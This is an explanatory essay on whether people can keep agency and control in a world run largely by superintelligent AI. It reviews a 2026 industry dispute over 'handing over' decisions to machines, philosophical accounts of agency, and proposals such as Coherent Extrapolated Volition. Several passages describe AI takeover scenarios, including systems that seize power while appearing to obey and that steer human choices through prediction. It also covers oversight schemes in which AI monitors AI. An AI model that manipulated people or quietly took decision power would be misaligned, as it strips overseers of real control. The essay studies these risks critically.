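# Human agency and participation in a world run largely by superintelligent machines

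## The problem, and the dispute over handing decisions to machines

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. No such system exists yet. The breadth of its abilities matters more than the margin by which it outperforms people. Chess programs beat every living player without changing the rest of society, but a system that beat everyone at nearly everything would change it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, process far more information at once, and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. He thinks they could replace companies and nations as well as individual workers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, describes something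 close to this in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful AI" can do anything a person can do at a computer, including giving directions to humans, more skilfully than the most capable human, and it can work alone for days or weeks.

Deciding is a cognitive task too, so machines could come to do it better than people. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical world in which robots make a company's hammers, AI agents run the business side, and a human is never the best candidate for any job. That would include the jobs of judges, central bankers and ministers. Such a world raises two separate questions, what is left for people to do and who decides how society is run. People could have full and busy lives, with gardens, choirs and children, but no say in how society is run. It is also possible that a few people could run society while hardly anybody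 else had anything that needed doing.

Some researchers reject the premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. If they are right, the problem is smaller and people have far more time to deal with it.

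### Why friendly machines do not settle it

Most public argument about AI concerns a different danger, that the machines will turn on people. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, addresses that danger but may fail. Suppose it succeeds, and the machines are honest, well-meaning and far more competent than any cabinet. Even if they run things because people asked them to do it well, it is still an open question who sets society's direction.

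Ezra Klein put the point as a bargain in a New York Times column, which a Bulgarian site translated as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*. He imagines that Americans can press a red button that makes China the supreme power, so far ahead that Americans can barely follow what is happening at the forefront of science or business. In exchange, they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work. They can never undo the choice. Klein then replaces China with AI. He also recounts an appearance on *The Daily Show* by Jacob Coxon, an AI industry whistleblower who had come to warn that AI might destroy humanity. When the host, Jon Stewart, mocked the utopia that AI companies promise, Coxon interrupted to say that he believed in it, a world where nobody has a job and fully automated production gives everyone a high income. Stewart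 objected to this good outcome, asking whether everybody would then just be acting in a play.

Klein's button brings about a handover, the transfer of important social decisions from people to AI systems. People can choose a handover, as in his story, or drift into one without ever deciding to.

As of November 2026, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mainly because AI was assisting the research, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026). The code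 figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is a much smaller role than deciding what to investigate. Still, people in the industry have begun to argue about handing decisions to machines as something that may happen in their lifetimes.

### Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's chief rivals. In August, he opened his team's blog by asking how to restructure a free society to preserve individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). On 22 October, he gave a lecture at Harvard on the answer he found most common among people who build AI, which he thought was a bad one. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

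Ball's argument starts with a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than its competitors, even those whose human staff use AI. Human involvement would then only slow the business down, so its managers and owners would have a strong incentive to hand over their decisions to the machines. Any owner who kept control would lose ground to those who gave it up. If this happened across the world economy, people would give up their leading place in commerce without anyone having proposed that they should. Over time, he thinks, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more.

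He does not claim to know what comes next, but human primacy ends in all three of these possible futures. If the machines held people in high regard, people might live very well on the proceeds. A small group of humans might instead end up with extraordinary wealth and power while everyone else had none. The third possibility is that nobody would have much say, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

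The argument's great strength is that it doesn't depend on the machines' motives. It does depend on the premise that human involvement *only* slows the business down. Where customers insist on dealing with a person, or a court accepts only a human signature, owners have a reason to keep somebody on. The premise also has to hold across most of the economy, since a few automated software firms would not lead the rest of the economy to automate. Ball offers the argument as a thought experiment, without data. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has a similar impression that, over recent decades, the best predictor of an organisation's success has been its willingness to trade with the future of the machine world, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goal. That is one insider's reading of business history, but it is the pattern one would expect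 if Ball were right.

There is less evidence for Ball's other claim, which is about what people in the industry believe. He says himself that they mostly whisper the view or leave it unsaid. When Axios asked him about it, he called it "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that only some of those who hold it think it good. So the "consensus" combines people who expect a handover with people who want one. A person can expect a handover and be horrified by it, as Ball is. He thinks humans should keep their primacy because they built the civilisation.

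His remedies immediately drew criticism. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of the lecture, reports that he wants companies to stop creating the kinds of system most likely to cause the problem, knowledge of AI to be restricted to a trusted few, and perhaps the state to take over the industry. It argues that the silent consensus may appeal to people because the alternative looks like a government-run monopoly. The criticism identifies a real weakness, since describing a drift is much easier than saying what would stop it on terms people would accept.

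### The exchange of November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed handing control to AI at a New York Times conference on 18 November, where he appeared with the company's president, Greg Brockman. Dmytro Sizov's *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме* (2026) reports Altman as saying that people in Silicon Valley increasingly talk of a gradual handover that will or should happen, and that he and Brockman both thought it a terrible idea. He said it could happen by accident as well as by intention, given the pressure on companies and what their competitors might try, but left open how to prevent it. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* also quotes him as saying it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. Elsewhere that month, he said that a cure for cancer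 in exchange for all future agency, control and voice was "a terrible sales pitch".

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, posted on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He added that he found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI that could keep improving itself without restraint.

Neither man named a company, but Madison Mills (2026) named Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, she reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She describes an analogy with self-driving cars. Just as people should drive less once statistics show that the car is safer than the driver, the reasoning goes, refusing to hand over control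 becomes irrational, and perhaps unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

It is unclear how widespread this view is. The article describes it both as "a common view" and as a consensus "among some employees", which are different findings, and its sources are anonymous. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has called for human control of AI in many public remarks and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This reply addresses the chief executive's position and how Claude is trained, but not what employees think. One prominent employee, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, has publicly disavowed the silent consensus.

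Mills also collected Amodei's statements on the subject. In February 2026 Amodei told The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and order humans around. The February remark applies at least as well to driving a car as to governing, and the prediction is about laboratories. Mills also reports Amodei saying that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

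The passage most useful to the critics is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on how AI could go well. He sketches one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", and adds that this could be "derived from human values". It would be unfair to read this as a programme, since he presents it as one option for the economy and the essay also has an extended section on using AI to help citizens settle disagreements and reach their own decisions. But even if the machines applied human values, they would still be making the decisions, and a person living in that economy might agree with all of them without having made any.

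Amodei replied on X the same day (NDTV Profit carries the full text). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides faster and better than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

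He then accused Axios of confusing two things. Handing government to AI is one, and he opposes it. The other is letting AI carry out specific tasks from end to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. On this he describes his view as mixed. Automation of this kind will save many lives, but he gives several reasons to hold back in places:

- If AI builds the next generation of AI too autonomously, the technology may improve faster than people can control or adjust to it. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision or understanding.
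- Some deployments may destroy jobs so quickly that society should slow or stop them.
- People may be unable to trust alignment research that an AI has done.
- People may simply prefer to do some things themselves, even where a machine does them better.

No single decision-maker should settle these cases, he wrote. Society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each settle some.

The distinction is sound and answers the crudest version of the charge, but it may not answer Ball's argument. In Ball's story, owners automate negotiation, then investment, then management. Each is a specific task, automated for a good commercial reason, but together these choices leave people no longer directing the economy, even though nobody has handed over government. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry is finding the two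 questions increasingly hard to separate. Amodei's own first reservation shows why, since building the next AI model is a task, yet whoever does it unsupervised has a large influence on what happens to everybody.

Amodei closed by attacking rivals who, he said, repeat slogans about human control while their products lean towards automation just as much as Anthropic's do. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him calling this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He has an obvious interest in saying so, just as OpenAI has an interest in being seen as the company that stands up for people. But if he is right about the products, that is evidence for Ball's view, because every firm is building towards an outcome it dislikes. Two days later, *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (EconoTimes, 2026)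 noted that Altman, Wang and Amodei all want people to keep authority over society's future. They differ over whether people might give up that authority or lose the ability to exercise it.

### Whether anyone has an alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry in his newsletter thezvi, checked Amodei's reply against his earlier public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest he found to a counterexample was a 2023 slide from an Anthropic presentation, which he doubts the company had fully approved. He also wonders what "democratic control" would mean in practice, which leads to his broader charge that "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that the companies know people do not want a handover but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of the new machines, will work something out.

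Mowshowitz's best example is a proposal he admires from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also believes that people should stay in control. Barak suggests using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that aligned ones stay ahead and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz points out that this works only if somebody caps the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce such a cap. Mowshowitz thinks every other alternative he has seen is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

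Mowshowitz, a well-informed critic, is describing only the plans he has come across. That doesn't show that no plan could work, and he himself asks for a better one. Six answers have been proposed.

- Each person could have a personal AI representative, a system that advises, bargains or votes for that person and answers to them.
- People could merge with machines, through implants, continuous augmentation or emulation of the brain, and so keep pace with them.
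- Societies could require a human being to approve important decisions before machines carry them out.
- Laws, votes and ownership could protect human power even when the economy no longer needs human labour.
- Engineers could design machines that leave people room to act, including in places where the machines would do better.
- Governments and companies could decline to build superintelligence.

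## What agency, control and participation mean

The six answers do not all protect the same thing. Requiring a human signature preserves somebody's power to say no, but most people will never hold the pen. Merging with machines might make a person far more capable and still leave her without a say in how her country is governed. To compare the answers, it helps to separate four notions that everyday speech runs together:

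- Agency is the capacity to form aims and to bring about outcomes because one has those aims.
- Control is the power to determine an outcome, including the power to stop or reverse it.
- Autonomy is governing one's own life by aims that are one's own and not the product of manipulation.
- Participation is taking a part in a shared decision or undertaking that makes some difference to it.

All four come in degrees. A person can have plenty of one in her own garden and none in national affairs. Of the four, control is closest to what engineers call empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future situation.

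A person can have some of agency, control, autonomy and participation without the others. A hermit who builds his own cabin has agency, control and autonomy, but he participates in nothing. A singer in a choir of two hundred participates, because her voice slightly changes how the choir sounds, but she controls neither the programme nor the tempo. A woman who inherits most of a company's shares and never opens its letters has control, because she could dismiss the board tomorrow. But she has no aims for the company that could shape what it does, and she takes no part in running it. A president whose adviser feeds him false reports has control, because his staff will carry out any order he gives, but his aims are the adviser's work. People under a tolerant colonial governor may have a good deal of autonomy, because they can choose their own religion, work and friends, but no influence on the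 law.

These concepts overlap slightly. Governing one's own life requires some capacity to form aims and act on them, so autonomy requires a little agency in one's own affairs. But for any particular outcome, such as a nation's laws, a person can have one without the others.

### Getting what one wants and bringing it about

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, distinguished two kinds of success as an agent. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, illustrates them with a woman who wants wars in two countries to end. She works on the peace process in one and has no connection with the other, and both wars end. Sen counts both outcomes as "realised agency success", because what she aimed at has happened. Only the end of the war she worked on also counts as "instrumental agency success", which requires that she played some role in the result.

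If a superintelligence ended every war on its own initiative, this woman would have complete realised success but no instrumental success. Klein's red button involves the same trade-off.

Keleher thinks Sen was wrong to call realised success a kind of agency. If Alex wants chocolate cake and Bailey bakes one, either after picking up the wrong packet of cake mix or to wreck Alex's diet, Alex's aim is achieved, but not through any power Alex has. Keleher would say that Alex has not acted, even if the cake may leave Alex better off. She seems right, at least if agency means bringing outcomes about *because* one has certain aims. People could live very pleasantly with hardly any agency if their wishes came true by luck, or because a machine's goals happened to match theirs.

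Sen also described an intermediate case, effective freedom. A person has it when someone else operates the controls and does what she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it. Executors give a dead man effective freedom when they carry out his will, and a representative gives it to her voters when she negotiates peace because they want it. If she negotiated the same peace to raise the value of her oil shares, the voters would not have effective freedom, even though they got the peace they wanted. Keleher ranks direct control as the most robust form of empowerment, followed by playing some role, effective freedom and, last, mere realisation.

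More control is not always better. People who post letters do not want to choose the van, route and collection time for each one, and having to do so would leave them less time for things they care about. So when machines take over many decisions, whether people lose anything important depends on which decisions they are and whether people could take them back. Keleher distinguishes access to resources from control over them, using the example of a woman who lives in a fine house with plenty to eat but is not allowed to invite a guest to dinner, and who could lose everything when her husband dies. Citizens living on a generous income from an automated economy could be in her position.

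Sen would say that people kept their effective freedom, even with no direct control left, if machines systematically did what people would choose and did it for that reason. This is a demanding standard, because the machines' reasons matter as well as their results. Suppose Bailey wrongly believes that Alex would choose tiramisu, makes that instead, and Alex enjoys it more than the cake. Alex has had a better dessert, but not one that Alex chose or would have chosen. A superintelligence that knew people's tastes better than they did would often give them things they enjoyed more but would not have chosen.

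Freedom also depends on the process that leads to an outcome. Keleher describes a voter who intends to vote for a candidate, but armed supporters force her to vote for that same candidate. Her ballot counts, so she has participated in the election, and she has cast the vote she wanted. Sen would still deny that she acted as an agent, because others forced the action on her.

### Trusting machines and letting them decide

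The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, has proposed terms for two ways of handing power to machines. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a draft posted for comment in March, distinguishes a trust handoff from a decision handoff. In a trust handoff, AI systems become able to take over if they chose to, so people are relying on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them.

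Trust handoffs and decision handoffs both have everyday versions. A programmer who lets Claude write most of his code has made a small trust handoff if tests indicate that Claude could plant security holes he would not notice. He makes a small decision handoff when he stops thinking about how to organise the files and accepts each suggestion unless it looks absurd at a glance.

Kokotajlo illustrates the large versions with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In September 2027 of the scenario, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 work inside an AI company. They are better than people at coding and hacking, they help run the security of their own network, and the company asks them to design and align their successor. If Agent-4 turned out to be disloyal, it and its descendants could quite plausibly take control of the world. This is a large trust handoff, although humans are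 still giving the orders. In one continuation, by July 2028, an army of superintelligences is under instructions to obey an Oversight Committee. The system negotiates and carries out a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Whenever members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. This is a large decision handoff, and it happened without any disobedience.

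Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. In this report's terms, the king has control without exercising much agency, and if he signs whatever he receives, it is doubtful that he participates.

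This prediction test is useful because an outsider can apply it without asking who has formal authority. But it can mislead when the vizier anticipates the king. If the vizier never proposes a war because he knows the king would refuse, nobody can understand his plans without understanding the king, and the king's veto prevents the war without being used or recorded. An Oversight Committee that approved everything might be a rubber stamp, or it might have firm views that its machines had learned to follow. To tell the difference, we would need to know what the machines would propose to a committee with different views.

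One reason to have two terms is that a trust handoff can come first, and people may not notice it. In the branch of *AI 2027* where the machines seize power, chief executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders, which the machines obey, for months after they could no longer have prevented the takeover. Kokotajlo wants to be able to tell the planners of such a project that they are handing off trust as soon as possible, without their replying that humans will still make all the important decisions, which could also be true.

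The opposite combination, letting machines decide without trusting them, would require machines that ran everything under surveillance so expert that they could not take over if they tried. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine, but he thinks there are good reasons to trust a system and still refuse to let it decide. For example, a charity's board might trust a candidate for chief executive never to lie to them or resist dismissal. They could still reject her because her values or appetite for risk differed from theirs, and she would take the organisation in a direction they did not want.

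His group guesses, without much confidence, that powerful people will hand off trust too early, while the risks are still high. It also guesses that they will hand off decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after he mostly gets in the way. One reader of the draft proposed a further category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by Agent-4. This seems to be a gap in the scheme, since such a president would pass most tests of control.

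Handing decisions to machines need not be permanent. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that the machines might return decisions to people, for instance if they concluded that taking them over had been a mistake by people's own standards. It therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place. A commenter replied that institutions can continue to exist formally while the people in them lose the ability to do the work. People would still review the machines' proposals, but reviewing a plan doesn't give them practice in making one, and their reviews could still sound competent long after they had lost that ability. If control includes the power to reverse an outcome, people could lose control this way even if no one took it from them.

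The concept of trust handoff has a more basic problem, which another reader raised under Kokotajlo's draft. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers everywhere could expropriate shareholders if they all united against them. Shareholders have therefore put workers in a position to take over, but it would be odd to say they have handed off trust, since workers have strong incentives not to take over. Kokotajlo's own spectrum has at one end diverse AI models from different companies that all watch one another and could take over only by colluding. Elsewhere in the draft, he offers machines watching machines as a way of *never* handing off trust. Someone who says humanity must avoid a trust handoff and someone who calls it inevitable may therefore have the same future in mind.

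Kokotajlo liked the comparison with workers, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his proposal, and asked for better terms. He accepted that the concept is hard to measure, but not that it is untestable. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI holds power or many competing ones do. That also seems the better way to use the term. Millions of workers have separate interests, and a general conspiracy among them would be slow and hard to keep secret, whereas thousands of copies of one model may have no separate interests. Saying that people have handed off trust is informative only if one adds how many systems would have to act together, and how easily they could.

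### An intervener who never intervenes

The king's unused veto raises the question of whether a power matters if nobody exercises it. Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, also imagined an unused power, held by someone who could overrule a person's choice but never needs to. He used the thought experiment to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

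In Frankfurt's story, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones will choose, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one option and never before the other. If Jones is about to choose something Black doesn't want, Black will change his choice by a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wanted, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt holds that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black there, because Black's readiness to act played no part in leading Jones to do it. Yet he also says of Jones: "What action he performs is not up to him." In a footnote, Frankfurt allows readers to replace Black with a machine.

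By the definitions above, Jones has agency, because he acts on his own aim and the result comes about through his action. He also seems to have autonomy in this choice, since the aim is his own, but he lacks control.

In one version of the story, from *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Black puts a device in Jones's brain to monitor his deliberation, because he wants Jones to vote for a particular candidate. Suppose that every voter has such a device and that a benevolent superintelligence operates them all. On election day a majority happens to favour the machine's candidate, so no device does anything, and she wins. The votes produced the result in the usual way, and in that sense each voter made some difference. But if they had all been inclined to vote the other way, the devices would have intervened and the result would have been the same. It seems natural to say that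 the voters participated in an election that could have gone only one way. Participation requires that one's contribution be among the causes of what happens, and control also requires that the outcome would have been different if people had decided differently.

A machine that would let people govern themselves unless they were about to make a grave mistake is like Black, but with good intentions. It would leave people alone as long as they chose sensibly, so even decades of undisturbed elections would not show whether the voters had control. Political philosophers call people in this position dominated, meaning they are subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used.

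Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, argues that Frankfurt's story is incoherent. The story needs a mechanism that could cause somebody to perform an action he cannot avoid performing, and she thinks this conflicts with what it means to act. On such a view, if Black's device pushed Jones's hand towards the ballot box, Jones would not be voting. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* says that those whom Frankfurt persuaded fell for a bad argument. These are serious objections to Frankfurt's claim about responsibility, but they do less to weaken the point about control. Even if Jones would not have been *acting* once the device had moved his hand, the ballot would still have gone to Black's candidate.

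### A machine that predicts every choice

Black needs only a twitch to go on. A superintelligence might know far more about Jones, and some people think this alone would make human control impossible. An online discussion titled *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* opens with the argument, whose author describes himself as confused about it. It has roughly these steps:

1. A superintelligence would understand a person better than she understands herself, and could predict how she would respond to any situation.
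2. It would also know enough about the world to arrange the situations she meets.
3. So it could bring about whatever outcome it wanted by choosing which situations to put her in.
4. Her choices would then be settled in advance, and her sense of being in control would be false.

On this view, creating the machine would be humans' last truly agentic act. An aligned machine might still give people the experience of choosing, but only because its makers had valued that experience.

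One reply is that if the universe is deterministic, all choices are settled in advance, with or without machines. Vladimir Nesov's *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* develops this point. He observes that the laws of physics already "carry out" everything people do, yet nobody concludes that people have no influence over their own actions. Predicting a person's action, or even performing it on their behalf, does not take away their agency over it. For example, a husband still chooses his own meal when his wife knows what he will order.

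The first step of the argument is therefore harmless by itself. The harm comes from the second and third steps, in which the machine manipulates people by using its predictions to choose what they will do. Several participants in the discussion reply that a machine could have the ability to manipulate people but no desire to. One of them imagines a genie that listens to a wish without influencing it, then carries it out in the spirit in which the person made it. This genie would check that the person was sure before granting a wish that would destroy the universe.

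A machine can knowingly influence someone's choice even if it doesn't aim to manipulate her. Suppose a woman asks it to describe two jobs, and it can foresee that she will take whichever one it describes first. Whichever order it uses, it will know what she is going to choose and will have influenced that choice. Even refusing to answer would have predictable effects. A human adviser has the same influence, but nobody blames him for it because he doesn't know he has it. The machine would need a way of deciding how to speak that doesn't depend on which choice it favors. It could describe the jobs in random order, or pick the description that would leave her best informed.

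*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines what such a limit might look like. In an invented conversation, an AI recommends that somebody read a certain essay before making a decision, and reports how much the recommendation could be steering him. The AI chose the essay from a fixed menu of ten million, which limits its influence to about 23 bits, since picking one item out of ten million takes about as much information as 23 yes-or-no answers. This is an ingenious way to put a number on steering, but choosing between two options takes only one bit, so 23 would be ample to tip the decision if the menu contained one essay that would persuade him each way. Even with a cap on how much the AI can steer him, he would still need to know what guides its choice of essay.

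Another participant in the discussion asks how much "slack" a machine's preferences would have. One extreme is a machine that very slightly prefers, by a billionth of a per cent, that a man sip his water at 10:04:22 rather than three seconds later, and arranges his surroundings so that he does. The other is a machine with no preferences about the world beyond some narrow task. The participant thinks that the man has lost all control but not necessarily his agency, which fits the definitions here, since he still drinks because he is thirsty. His autonomy depends on whether the machine only changed his surroundings, such as by moving the glass closer, or changed his aims by making him want water at that moment.

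One writer asked what it would mean to leave people in control if a machine could get them to ask for something terrible without ever coercing them. The only answer he could think of was to force the machine to treat the human mind as a black box that it must not influence. That cannot be quite right, because people want advice and want to hear when they are mistaken. Leaving people in control therefore requires distinguishing influence that lets a person make her own decision from influence that makes it for her. The distinction is harder to draw when the machine can foresee the effect of every sentence it utters, but that does not show that there is no difference.

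### Acting on what people would decide

A machine that knew people this well could work out what they would want if they were better informed, and do it without asking them. The best-known proposal of this kind is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He chooses box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he wants the box only for the diamond. Someone who knew where the diamond was and simply handed him box A would not be helping him.

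Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should do this for everybody. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not. He used three rough measures of when to be careful:

- Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is.
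- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once somebody explained it, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

He did not mean this to be a permanent government. The procedure would first work out what people would want in its place, and could then rewrite or abolish itself. He considered letting a "Last Judge" see the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before anyone irrevocably started the machine. One of his stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and he expected direct voting to replace the machine once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

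How much agency this would leave people depends on what the machine corrects. Fred's boxes are the easy case, because Fred's aim was always the diamond and the machine corrects only a mistaken fact. That comfortably meets Sen's standard for effective freedom. The tiramisu is harder, because Alex's aim was cake. The more the machine moves from correcting people's facts to improving their characters, the more it acts on the wishes of somebody they might have become. Yudkowsky would not let human beings do this to each other. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them. He thought different precautions applied to machines. A machine may well extrapolate better, but that answers only the worry about error, and Fred can still object that his disagreement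 made no difference.

One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, Samantha Atkins, objected that the result would be an alien gift, a fix from outside, instead of humanity growing up and solving its own problems. He replied that it would give people a breathing space in which to grow up, and that he would call it humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level", since human programmers and donors had intended it. He conceded that responsibility for the machine's specific choices would be hard to trace, because perhaps no individual would ever have intended them. If agency means bringing things about because one has certain aims, this is a large concession, since the programmers would have exercised agency once, on behalf of everyone, and most other people would not have exercised it at all.

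Nesov worries instead that anything people say they want in a superintelligent world may already be the product of the machines' influence. Different experiences lead the same person to develop in very different ways, and a machine could choose those experiences. He proposes considering all of a person's "hypothetical histories", meaning every life story she could have had under every possible set of influences. The whole collection depends only on her, even though what happens to her determines which history comes true. One can then set aside the histories in which something rewrites her brain into something else, since decisions made after that are no longer hers. The remaining histories include some with no superintelligence or gifted swindlers, and some in which she slowly gets better at thinking, with tools that do not steer her. Her decisions across all these histories show what she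 would legitimately decide.

Nesov argues that a superintelligence can't make people unnecessary. He compares a person to a computer program. A machine that doesn't follow a program's steps is running something else. Similarly, a process that doesn't go through how a person would decide isn't following that person's decisions. Too much help from a superintelligence would spoil those decisions, so they would still have to be made "the hard way".

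The construction is a good answer to the claim that human decisions *must* become meaningless once something cleverer exists. It is less useful for finding out what anybody decides. In some of her histories the woman becomes a nun and in others a naval officer, and the two will disagree about much. The collection of histories may not depend on the path her life took, but any single verdict drawn from it depends on how much weight each history gets. Nesov would leave the weighting mostly to the person's own decisions within the histories, which should settle into a stable answer. That might work, but he does not show that it does, or that there would be only one stable answer. A commenter objected that people who defer to machines may never develop skills such as controlling their short-term urges. Nesov answered that he was addressing a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary.

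Taking part in a decision involves doing something, so a person does not take part merely because a machine consults a model of them. The outcome does depend on the person in one sense, since a different person would have produced a different model and perhaps a different result. But an insurer's premiums also depend on how its customers drive, and the customers do not take part in setting them.

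The two proposals differ on whether anyone takes part. Yudkowsky wanted the machine's models to be too coarse to be people themselves, partly because it would be wrong to create people just to predict others. In his version nobody deliberates, and the machine only forecasts what people would conclude if they did. Forecasting a vote, even accurately, is not the same as holding one. For Nesov, the reasoning inside the histories is the person's own work, and he accepts that people might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination. If he is right about that, somebody does take part. But a woman sitting in her kitchen while this goes on has not done anything. She cannot refuse, bargain, or change her mind because of something a neighbour said that morning. At best she has effective freedom, as does a dead man whose executors follow his will, but he took part by writing it.

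*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* expects machines in charge of important decisions to show people proposals and listen to what they think, and to interview actual humans about their values instead of simulated ones. Asking real people would be different from simulating them, because a real person can be stubborn or ask for a week to think. Yudkowsky distinguished his machine's output from his own judgement. Asked what would happen if somebody disagreed with it, he wrote that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match, and that he would need to go on making his own decisions, "so that someday I can grow up and vote".

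## Why it might matter that people decide for themselves

Yudkowsky wanted to go on making his own decisions even if a machine could work out better ones. Many people would say the same, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons stop applying once the machine really does know better. A reason can treat deciding as having instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else, or final value, which is value for its own sake. Someone who decides for herself only because she chooses well has no reason to continue once something else chooses better. There are five main reasons for valuing agency:

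- People know their own interests best. This is instrumental.
- Deciding protects people against misrule and lets them correct mistakes. This is also instrumental.
- Deciding develops a person's abilities and character. This is instrumental if the abilities matter for what she can do with them, and final if having them is part of living well.
- A life should be one's own work. This is final.
- Being decided for is an insult to one's standing as an adult among equals. This is final too, since the insult is bad even if everything else goes well.

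### Which reasons survive a machine that knows better

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives three reasons not to simply follow custom, which is in effect the advice of earlier generations. Their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, their advice may not suit a person whose character or circumstances are unusual. And even when a custom is good and suits the person, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop that person's mind.

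If a superintelligence had wide experience, interpreted it correctly and could fit its advice to even an unusual person, people would no longer know their own interests best. There might be exceptions where a person's interests don't exist until she decides. A woman who would be equally happy as a nurse or a carpenter, depending on which she committed to, has no hidden preference for a machine to discover. But the machine would choose no worse than she would, so we would need some other reason to leave the choice to her.

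Protection against misrule is harder to dismiss. Mill recounts how people who had lived under hereditary rulers came to want magistrates who would be "their tenants or delegates, revocable at their pleasure", because only this seemed to make them completely safe from abuse. A wise and kind machine would not abuse anybody, but people would have to know that they had one, and a machine clever enough to govern well might also be clever enough to seem kind when it wasn't. This reason holds for as long as people cannot check the machine's aims. It supports only the power to dismiss the machine, though, and people could keep that power without making any of the everyday decisions, provided they could still recognise when to use it.

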